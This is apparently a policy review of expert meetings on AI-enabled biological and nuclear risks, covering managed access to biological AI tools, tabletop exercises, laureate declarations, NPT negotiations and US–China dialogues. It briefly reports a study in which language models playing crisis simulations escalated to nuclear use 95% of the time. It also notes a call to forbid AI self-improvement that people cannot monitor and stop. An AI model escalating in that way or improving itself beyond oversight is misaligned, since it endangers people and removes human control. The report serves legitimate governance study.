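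The forum's newest working group may be more useful than the statement. NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, set it up in the summer of 2026 with experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States who test AI models for biological capabilities. Developers use such tests to decide whether to restrict a model, but one organisation's results are hard to compare with another's. NTI wants the group to distinguish what a test examines from what its results can establish (NTI, 2026). For instance, a high score on virology questions shows that a model can give correct answers about virology, but not whether the model's safeguards work or whether a person would achieve more with its help.

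### Deciding who may use a tool

The most detailed proposal for managed access is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which NTI published in January 2026. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and security experts and discussed a draft with them at an online workshop. More than 30 people contributed, but the two authors alone are responsible for the text.

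Carter and Butchello distinguish two ways a developer can give someone access to an AI model. The developer can hand over the full model, meaning its code, training data and weights. The user can then alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. Or the developer can keep the model on its own computers and let users send it requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then watch for unusual requests and cut off a user's access.

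| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Covers many kinds of organism, but nobody has tested its output in a laboratory | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Users who also have a reason to need the tool | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
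| 4. High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | Users who also have a specific project that requires it | Users who also have a reason to need the tool |

*The managed access framework, simplified from Carter and Butchello.*

Above level 1, using the API lowers the requirement by one level, because the developer can still supervise how the model is used. Before letting a university researcher download a level 4 model, the developer would confirm her email address and institution, check her identity document or speak to her by video, and look for publications or other evidence that she works in science. It would also ask for proof of the project, such as a grant, and might contact a colleague who knows about it. She would not have to document a project if she only wanted to use the API. The checks resemble those DNA suppliers make on their customers, but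 even the strictest are lighter than what suppliers often require for their riskiest orders.

An API can also widen access, because researchers can use a large model without owning powerful computers or knowing how to run it. But the identity checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria so that scientists in poorer countries would not lose out, and one wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated system. Human review would be fairer but slower and more expensive, and a small university laboratory might not be able to sustain it.

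A shared platform could take over the work, but someone would have to pay for it and users would have to trust it. Scientists abroad might hesitate to register with an American government laboratory, for example.

Restricting a tool can also make it harder for the scientists who made it to publish their work. A group at an American national laboratory built a detailed model of how outbreaks would spread through the United States, and its government sponsor restricted it to federal agencies. The group runs the model when an agency requests it and briefs that agency on the results. The group told Carter and Butchello that few journals would publish its findings without open access to the model.

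The weakest part of the framework is assigning a tool to a level. There is no established method, and many developers have no biosecurity experts to ask. Carter and Butchello list warning signs, such as new laboratory data on pathogens or an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, but a developer who wants to publish everything still has a reason to choose a low level. The framework also does not help with models that are already public. It still improves on the protein designers' pledge, because a developer who wants to limit access can now look up what that involves.

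### A fictional pandemic in Munich

In February 2025, NTI ran a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants, including the chief executive and a senior scientist of Twist Bioscience, a German army microbiologist, a counterterrorism specialist and two Chinese experts.

In the scenario, an unusual disease appears in several cities in the fictional country of Ankovia in July 2026. It spreads to 12 other countries, and by August investigators have traced it to an extremist group that posed as a biotechnology start-up and used AI tools to engineer a virus. A year later, about 60 million people have died and countries have begun distributing a vaccine.

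Unlike the players in Clade X, the participants did not have to manage the crisis. In the first two stages, they discussed how such tools work and what makes them risky. In the last stage, they acted as an international commission of inquiry and considered six ways to prevent a repeat. They judged how effective and feasible each option was and how much it might hold back useful science, then said whether to adopt it, reject it or study it further.

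| Option | How the participants judged it |
|---|---|
| Managed access | Most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to slow science if done well |
| Incentives, such as safety conditions on grants | Supported, especially within individual countries |
| Screening built into design tools | Potentially effective, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but possibly no more than "security theater" |
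| Penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided |
| Restrictions on training data | Least popular; most would reject them or consider only limited use |

*Options considered in the Munich exercise, from Severance and colleagues.*

The participants' rejection of limits on training data should be treated with some caution, because they largely rejected a different policy from the one proposed. The organisers had proposed restricting only data that are not yet public or that scientists have yet to produce. The participants mainly objected that the necessary data are already widely available, and said little about private or future data.

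They also agreed that people who build biological AI tools should take the lead in making them safe, and several cited the DNA synthesis industry as a model. Two of the 14 worked for a DNA manufacturer, but none worked for a frontier AI developer, whose staff might have said more about the cost of making the tools safe.

Severance and colleagues then made four recommendations of their own, which they say do not necessarily reflect the participants' views:

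- Governments, industry and charitable funders should pay for research on safeguards.
- Governments should set up AI safety institutes that also cover biology.
- Countries should share good practice through a global platform.
- Scientists and security agencies should use AI to detect outbreaks and develop treatments.

They give NTI's own forum as an example of such a platform. The participants had supported an international forum in principle but were wary of creating new formal bodies and wanted to improve existing arrangements where possible.

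### What people learn from an exercise

A report can recommend managed access, sanctions and codes of conduct together, but participants in an exercise have to say which they would reject, and they immediately hear why others disagree. In Munich, this exposed the split over sanctions. Participants also argued about how useful AI would be to governments. One pointed out that states usually have the experts they need for a biological weapon and so have less use for AI. Another thought AI would help terrorists mainly with attack and governments mainly with defence. People who have argued about these questions together may also find it easier to call each other in a real emergency.

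Officials who have skimmed several warnings about chatbots are more likely to remember a live demonstration, such as the test tubes that Rocco Casagrande carried into his briefing. If they had assumed that a chatbot could offer nothing useful, he gave them a reason to reconsider.

Neither method provides evidence of how likely an attack is. The Munich death toll came from a computer model whose builders chose its inputs. They assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at first, and that measures such as masks and distancing would cut this by 40% after a month, to 1.44, which is still high enough for an outbreak to grow. A 60% cut would have lowered it to 0.96, and the outbreak would have shrunk. The modellers took the 2.4 and the 40% from real outbreaks, but they invented the share of patients who became severely ill.

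The model also starts after the attackers have succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group must get through five stages, from recruiting scientists to releasing the agent, and has a one-in-three chance at each. It would succeed about once in 243 attempts. The organisers of an exercise base the scenario on that one success and leave out the 242 failures. Psychologists have also found that adding details can make a story seem more likely, even though each extra detail makes it less likely.

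Severance and colleagues report that participants found the scenario realistic, but several described it as the kind of event that worries security professionals despite its assumed low probability. A demonstration has a similar limitation, because the audience sees a success that an expert selected and does not learn how often other people tried and failed. NTI points out that even the systematic tests that the forum's working group studies do not directly measure biological risk.

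An exercise can reveal a problem worth fixing whether or not an attack is likely. For example, it might show that none of the participants knows who should investigate a suspicious order for DNA.

### Three workshops compared

Three workshops on the same subject show how much the format affects the result.

| Workshop | Participants | Format | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and NTI, Paris, February 2025 | About 25 | Advance questionnaires and three discussions | Eight broad actions and support for "if–then" thresholds |
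| Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute, Washington, June 2025 | More than 50 | Three background papers and a roundtable | Three findings and five policy options |
| RAND and Helena, Washington, January 2026 | 22 | Two days of work in small teams | A set of safeguards with outline plans for carrying them out |

The Paris organisers wanted rules that would work across several possible futures for AI, and the "if–then" thresholds that participants favoured suit that aim. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues write that such thresholds allow timely action even when nobody can fully quantify the risk. The eight actions they list are more general and include better coordination between agencies, clearer communication about risk and "coalitions of the willing". All the participants came from advanced industrial economies. This may have made agreement easier, but it left out many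 countries that would have to apply the rules.

The Washington roundtable was larger and included staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, as well as officials from a national commission on biotechnology. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants thought the biggest obstacle was that testing could not keep up with new models. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. The federation drew five policy options from the discussion and its own later analysis, but participants did not endorse them. The first two respond to the testing problem with a rapid government programme to measure uplift and steady funding for research. The other three are stronger DNA screening, managed access and better coordination within the federal government.

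Participants at the roundtable also considered what to do if prevention fails. They favoured several layers of defence, including systems to detect an outbreak early. The federation cites BioWatch, an American programme meant to detect biological attacks on cities, as a cautionary example. Harmless natural microbes often set off its alarms, which made officials trust it less.

RAND's later workshop went furthest towards planning. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the workshop divided AI researchers, company leaders, ethicists and security experts into teams. Each team worked on part of the path from an AI model to a biological attack, such as the model's abilities or supply-chain weaknesses. The teams had to consider what each safeguard depended on, how it might fail and who would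 be responsible for it. The resulting plans were preliminary, but officials can do more with them than with a general call for coordination. A group of 22 can work this way in two days, but it would be difficult for a roundtable of more than 50.

### Repetition and influence

The Paris, Munich and Washington recommendations and NTI's framework all include managed access or something close to it. Calls for better testing and closer cooperation between government and industry are almost as common. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the groups had been independent, but many of the reports come from the same small community. Three of the 14 people at the Munich exercise later signed the forum's statement, as did three of the exercise report's four authors. Sarah Carter also signed it, and RAND researchers contributed to her framework.

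Repetition has some use, because officials change jobs and may come across an idea only the third time someone proposes it. But a new meeting adds most when it settles a question that earlier ones left open. Carter and Butchello did this by specifying the checks for each level of access, and the RAND teams by considering how safeguards could fail. The Munich participants also proposed checking financial transactions and purchases of laboratory equipment for signs that someone is preparing an attack, an idea that gets less attention than screening or access. They suggested learning from how regulators trace cryptocurrency.

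Much of the clearest follow-up has come from the organisers. In June 2024, participants in a meeting held by NTI proposed pilot projects to safeguard biological design tools, and NTI has since worked on several. Some organisations outside NTI were already managing access before NTI's framework appeared. In October 2025, Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation announced tiered access to the data from their study of DNA screening. CEPI, the vaccine funder, had committed to a platform for sharing its biological AI tools before its staff advised Carter and Butchello. The framework may mostly describe good practice that already existed.

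Government decisions that began with one of these meetings are harder to find. The White House rule of November 2026 strengthened DNA screening, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested, but officials had started working on the rule before the roundtable. The call from Munich for national AI safety institutes repeated a commitment that ten countries and the European Union had made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic concluded that only verified users should have its most advanced biological capabilities, which is a form of managed access, but the company based this conclusion on misuse of its own models.

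Workshops can also contribute to formal studies, which take longer but may influence officials more. With support from CEPI, the National Academy of Medicine (2026) planned a two-day workshop for August 2026 on how biological risks from AI may develop over the next decade. Its proceedings are meant to inform a consensus study, whose committee must agree on its conclusions and respond to outside reviewers before publishing.

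## What have meetings on AI and nuclear weapons produced?

Meetings on AI and nuclear weapons have produced two declarations by Nobel laureates, an American report that sorts the risks, and a sentence on human control that about 60 governments endorsed in Seoul in 2024. None of these is binding. In May 2026, negotiators at the NPT review conference dropped similar wording from a text that the conference then failed to adopt.

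Almost everyone at these meetings agrees that a person should make the decision to launch. They find it harder to say how much of the work leading up to that decision may be left to software.

### Where AI could come in

The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research in Washington on 10 February 2026. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (March 2026) lists eight uses of AI that participants identified, including researching weapons, predicting when equipment will need repair, watching for attacks, planning strikes, advising a president and transmitting orders.

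The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, according to a speech by Daryl Kimball published as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). AI already helps the command's staff interpret large streams of data.

One worry is that AI could mistake a false alarm for a real attack. In November 1979 an American warning computer signalled an attack because someone had loaded a training tape into it while it was in live use. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains exactly what the sensors would report. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to see the mistake.

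Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who wrote a paper for the Washington roundtable, is less worried. American warning systems are already highly automated, and he thinks AI would add only modestly to the risk of a false alarm. AI could also draw on other evidence, such as how ready the rival's forces are. Such evidence might have helped in 1979, but only if the system's designers had thought to include it.

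The second worry is that people will trust the machine too much. Lin imagines a fully automated system that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still makes the decision, which technically meets a promise to keep a human "in the loop", but has no other information with which to judge the recommendation.

AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide, although it might lengthen it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile will arrive in 20 minutes. Analysts need six minutes to confirm the warning and the forces need four to receive an order, which leaves the president ten. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, the president has 14. But if commanders use the saved time to act sooner, the president gains nothing and the analysts have less time to find an error. One speaker at the roundtable pointed out that delay can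 calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

### Would a leader give up the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the sceptics' case. In a well-publicised King's College London study, language models playing out international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The article argues that this would matter only if a leader let a model decide or asked it what to do, and it considers both extremely unlikely. It argues that elected politicians would face a public outcry and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

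Lin likewise knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. But the Soviet Union came close with Perimetr, a semi-automated system that Long describes. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust the military enough to delegate the decision, yet they wanted to be sure of retaliating. Long thinks a ruler in that position today might be tempted by an AI that imitates his judgement. The sceptics are probably right that most governments would not let a computer decide, but they are too confident that none would.

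The more common reply is that AI can influence a decision without making it. Long shows how this could happen gradually. American presidents have a binder of reference material, known as the Black Book, to help them decide quickly. An official could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. Software might later offer information the president seems to be looking for, and eventually recommend options with their advantages and drawbacks. Each step is arguably reasonable, and the president never hands over the decision.

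AI Frontiers accepts part of this. It warns that AI could increase leaders' overconfidence and help deceive them, and that it is speeding up the arms race. It also says new missiles that use AI to steer around defences could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The article therefore gives limits on such missiles priority over "purely symbolic" promises about AI.

### Sorting uses by risk

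Participants at the Washington roundtable thought it unhelpful to be simply for or against AI in nuclear systems. They wanted people to say which system they meant, what it would do and what role a person would keep.

The federation also recommends "firebreaks" that would require new testing and authorisation before a tool is moved into more sensitive work. For example, an agency might buy a program to help analysts sort satellite images and later connect it to the system that warns of attacks, where a mistake would have far worse consequences.

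Participants called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They therefore doubted that a general safety certificate would be much use and wanted testers to study the people and the software together. They were also sceptical that governments could copy the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI.

The federation based its recommendations on the discussion and its own analysis, and individual participants did not endorse them. An official could still use them to write a purchasing rule, which would be much harder with either of the laureates' declarations.

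### The Chicago assembly of 2025

The first Nobel assembly devoted to nuclear threats met at the University of Chicago on 14–16 July 2025, mostly behind closed doors. The organisers were a group of laureates, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the university's Existential Risk Laboratory and Pugwash.

About 20 laureates and about 60 nuclear experts attended the gathering, according to an editor's note with the declaration of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025). The group that issued the declaration included 13 laureates and 40 experts (University of Chicago, 2025), so some people probably attended without signing.

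AI takes up one paragraph of a declaration that is mainly about nuclear diplomacy. The signatories asked all states to talk more about the scientific, legal and military implications of AI. They asked nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command, and to allow more time to check information and decide what to do. The university's account also mentions a proposal to use AI to help detect nuclear tests, but the published declaration does not include it.

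The most specific request was for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The signatories acknowledged that AI is fallible and justified the request on the grounds that humans are too. This would be a substantial change in the United States, where the president alone can order a launch. A second person could restrain a reckless or confused leader, but would offer less protection against a false alarm if both people relied on the same warning information.

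### Castel Gandolfo and Rome in 2026

A year later, the subject that had received one paragraph was in the title of a meeting. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met on 14–16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that more than 200 people took part. They included nuclear specialists, religious leaders, AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics. The participants announced their declaration at Rome's city hall on the last day.

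The Vatican gave the assembly papal support as well as a venue. Two months earlier, Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, which urged governments and the public not to leave the main decisions about AI to technology elites. The participants took up his call for an "unarmed and disarming peace". Papal support can bring the subject to people who would not read a report on nuclear command. The Holy See is also a party to the NPT, so its diplomats could raise the assembly's proposals at the treaty's meetings.

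AI companies attended, a change from the Chicago assembly's emphasis on nuclear experts. Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on the panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems with Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment and Kimball, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026).

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration, contains six principles. It says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control.

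### What "reckless" leaves open

The declaration does not define "reckless". In ordinary legal usage, a person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason. A criminal court can apply that definition because it can examine what the accused knew. The definition is less suited to arms control, because each government will say it tested its own software carefully, and its rivals cannot see the tests.

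The declaration's stated purpose, to maintain meaningful human control, does not settle the question either, because that term is also undefined. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* describes the difficulty of defining such control as a recurrent theme of the meeting. Long's ranking of possible uses shows where governments would probably disagree.

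| Use of AI | Long's view of the risk | Would the treaty ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when parts will fail | Low | Almost certainly not |
| Combining satellite and radar warnings | Modest compared with today's systems | Perhaps, if testing were poor or staff could not check the data |
| Recommending options to a leader | Rises as the advice becomes more active | Unclear, since the leader could still refuse |
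| Reassigning missiles to targets during an attack | High, even with the president's authority | Unclear, since a person ordered the attack but software changed it |
| Launching without a leader's decision | Extreme | Yes |

*Risks as judged by Long, with one reading of the Rome Declaration's wording.*

Prohibiting only "reckless" uses does have a practical advantage. A treaty against all integration would require the United States to remove software its nuclear forces already use, and would also ban uses that make accidents less likely. The narrower ban allows AI to be used for maintenance and perhaps for better warning, but it would also let a nuclear-armed state join the treaty without changing anything.

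Negotiators could replace the adjective with a list of banned functions, such as starting a launch or changing its targets. They could also require safeguards, like having staff confirm any warning through a channel the AI system does not control. Such a treaty would still be hard to verify because, as Lin points out, a determined government could fairly easily disguise a program's purpose. But a country's own officers and legislators could check its systems against a specific list.

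A treaty on AI in nuclear command systems would also not cover dangers from AI used elsewhere. If AI helped one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. In Lin's example, an AI system authorised to attack satellites in a conventional war destroys some that also serve nuclear forces.

### The cost of a wide agenda

The Rome Declaration goes well beyond nuclear command. It calls on governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development possible. It would also forbid fully automated self-improvement by AI systems unless people can monitor and stop it, and would make developers liable if their models depart from published principles. It calls for negotiations, with an agreed timetable, to eliminate nuclear weapons. Other passages cover education and data sharing.

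Some of this breadth makes sense. The declaration asks states to move away from launch-on-warning, the practice of firing missiles before an apparent attack arrives. A false alarm from an AI system is much more dangerous in a country prepared to launch on warning. Changing that policy would reduce the danger whether or not the software worked, and would not require access to anyone's code.

The link with slowing frontier AI is weaker. A pause in developing new models would not remove the AI already installed in a warning centre, and that AI may be older and more specialised than frontier models. A pause might give governments time to write rules for nuclear command, but they could write those rules without one.

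Combining the demands also shrinks the group that can support all of them. A general might favour strict testing of warning software but reject abolition, and a company might refuse to work on launch systems but oppose new liability. The treaty most needs the agreement of the nuclear-armed states, which are spending heavily on their arsenals and are unlikely to sign a text that condemns them. The Chicago declaration also called abolition the only real way to remove the risk, but it asked leaders for "pragmatic actions" that they could take separately.

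A wide agenda helps build a public movement, and peace groups, religious leaders and AI workers could each find their own cause in the Rome text. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published their own appeal, asking the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. The assembly's organisers could now offer the nuclear command proposals to officials separately. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value depends on governments turning it into rules and developers making their systems transparent.

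### What governments have accepted

At the first government summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint that called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. Support fell further in A Coruña in February 2026, when 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

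The Seoul text is more useful than it looks because it includes the word "informing". In 2024, Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but most experts see the more likely danger in the warning and advice that inform that decision. According to Lin, the United States and France had already used the same wording in their own commitments. He finds its scope unclear because no government has said whether "all actions" includes judging early-warning data.

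A summit declaration can go ahead without reluctant governments, but the NPT review conference needs consensus among 191 members. Its treatment of AI in the spring of 2026 shows how much harder consensus is to reach.

The first draft of the conference's final document called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, and several thought the draft too weak on AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Elbahtimy, in *One Day To Go*, found that the second revision still called for "full and effective" human control and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. The third revision removed both and mentioned only discussions on the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", in a longer list of ways to reduce risk.

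It is not certain who was responsible. InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the wording on AI in nuclear command, but other published accounts do not confirm this. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes a broader joint effort by the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty to remove specific disarmament commitments. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, was also cutting the text from 13 pages to eight in the hope of reaching consensus.

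The cuts did not produce agreement on the document. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. Viet never put the document to the conference. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he said, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

At least three of the five recognised nuclear powers had already promised human control in their own statements, so the principle was probably not the main obstacle for most of them. But if they had accepted it in an NPT document, other members could have asked them to account for it at later conferences. The draft would also have required the nuclear powers to discuss their national reports in person at the next conference, in 2031. Preparatory meetings for that conference begin in 2028.

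## Can meetings between American and Chinese experts reach their governments?

The United States and China can reach an understanding on AI without waiting for the other NPT members, as they did in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. American and Chinese experts had discussed the same principle in private for years, and some of them are proud of the result. There is good evidence that such experts talk to officials, but much less evidence that officials act on what they hear.

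### Inside the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Scholars from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy agreed on the dialogue after a forum in Beijing in July 2019, and held the first round that October. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They usually meet in third countries, with money from two private foundations.

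Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives the fullest account of the members and their methods. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, led the American team. His team has included Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Chris Meserole, who now heads the Frontier Model Forum. Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre has taken part on the Chinese side from the start. She said her team could draw on a pool of more than 20 experts, who also meet between rounds.

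Before the early rounds, each team wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considered these memos among the most useful work the teams did. If American officials believe that China does not understand the failures, they may expect it to deploy unsafe systems quickly and feel pressure to cut their own testing. A memo in which Chinese experts describe the same failures weakens that reasoning.

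Schneider then introduced fictional crises, including accidents with AI-enabled weapons. Schneider deliberately withheld which country's system had gone wrong, so participants could discuss the accident without defending their own government. In some later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

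The teams spent much of their time on definitions. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024) explains that they compared the definitions their governments had already published instead of negotiating shared ones. This is why they could publish a glossary that August and Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) could still report that they had no mutually agreed one. A side-by-side glossary helps an official notice that a Chinese counterpart means something different by "autonomous", but the two governments would still have to settle the difference.

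R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. They therefore rely on outsiders to explore ideas, which officials can then adopt or disown.

### Did the experts prepare the Lima statement?

In January 2025 Kahl said that the experts had agreed, among other points, on human control of nuclear launch decisions, and that they were "proud" that Biden and Xi had endorsed it. He did not say that either president's staff had got the idea from the experts.

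The April 2024 article reported this agreement seven months before the Lima meeting and advised the officials who were about to open the first government talks on AI, so the timing is consistent with the experts having influenced their governments. But American officials probably didn't need five years of seminars to think of the idea, because many other people had it too. A year before Lima, experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) already thought a deal could include a pledge on AI in nuclear systems. The United States had also made its own commitment to human control. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the principle a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, according to Arpu's *AI Out of Nuclear Launch Decisions, Say US and China*.

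The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing than in Washington. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while the experts were still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. Chinese officials may therefore have had more use for a principle that their own scholars had already tried out in discussions with Americans. This is an inference, because no published record shows what the Chinese members told their government. Xi may have accepted the Lima wording because the experts' work had made it easier to accept, or simply because it was narrower than the Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier.

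The official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, do little to explain the statement. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four attendees, that the Chinese delegation dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations. It is therefore plausible that the experts' work contributed to the statement, but nobody has shown that it was necessary, and historians of Pugwash face much the same gap in the evidence.

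### Two other dialogues and their contact with officials

There is better evidence of direct contact with government for another series of talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that the American members met Pentagon officials before a session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. One of the American members was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre.

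Another participant, who was anonymous, claimed that without track 2 dialogues, the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 would probably not have produced results on AI. That is possible, but the leaders had other prompts. Before the summit, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI. It also proposed a joint advisory group of scientists modelled on track 2.

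In one of the group's exercises, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Green-Land" to kill a pilot from "Blue-Land". Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe Green-Land's explanation unless it could show how it had tested the weapon. They then drafted standards for testing and for investigating accidents. The discussions could be tense. During one about acceptable error rates, a Chinese official, perhaps joking, suggested a safety level of 75% and asked whether the cost was one dead American.

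Experts can also reach sensible conclusions that governments ignore. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) led a three-year dialogue on cyber threats to nuclear command. The danger was that a hacker's intrusion might look like preparation for a nuclear attack. Levite and colleagues report that the Chinese participants included a former scholar at the military's National Defense University. Jiang (2026) writes that what the two governments then agreed did not reflect the dialogue's points.

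### A working group on AI and biology

The Thailand talks were probably part of the dialogue run by INHR, an organisation with an arm in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. DefenseScoop did not name the organisers, but the place, the month and the plan to discuss biological weapons all match that dialogue. INHR and CNAS call it trilateral because it includes Americans, Chinese and an international group. The participants, who include retired generals and diplomats, come from 13 countries, among them Russia and India.

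Their working group on AI and biology began in May 2024 and met during 2025 in Geneva, Shanghai and online. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* contains 20 proposals. Many are familiar from other meetings, such as screening DNA orders, customers and desktop synthesis machines. Others are less common:

- Testers should examine AI models together with the robots and software they can control, instead of one model at a time.
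- Testers should use safe substitutes wherever a laboratory check could itself create something dangerous.
- Governments should consider binding rules where competition stops companies from adopting safeguards voluntarily.
- Each government should name an office that others can contact about AI and biological security.

Fifteen organisations endorsed the list, including Johns Hopkins' health security centre, a biosecurity centre at Tianjin University and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Proposals this specific rarely get such broad support across the two countries. CNAS experts helped to draft the list, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing recommendations, and the list may not reflect every participant's views. No government has endorsed it. The contact office may be the easiest proposal to adopt, because it would cost little and would not restrict research.

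### What Sisson and Jiang proposed

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang published their proposals shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026. Neither government had publicly endorsed them.

The first is a set of red lines. Sisson would allow only people to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

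Suppose an American program that hunts for intruders follows one into a Chinese network and shuts down a server that also carries warnings of nuclear attack. Chinese officers might see this as the start of an attack, even though the program's owners might call it defence. A red line would have to cover such automatic responses to be of much use, but a military that depends on fast cyber defence would be reluctant to accept that.

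Jiang's second idea, a shared definition of meaningful human control, would continue the glossary's unfinished work. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and proposes dividing nuclear operations into steps so that experts can identify the risks of each. Governments could then define human control separately for judging a warning and for ordering a launch.

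The third idea is a military hotline for AI incidents. In the example, Washington could tell Beijing that the shutdown was unintended before Chinese commanders responded. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. A hotline might work better after an AI accident if the country at fault wants to call. But if the program were Chinese, an officer in Beijing might still have to wait for permission, and the Americans would still need a reason to believe the explanation. The testing and investigation standards discussed in Thailand would help give them one.

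### The incident channel of 2026

At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that both sides were alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview, and that this had led them to explore an emergency channel.

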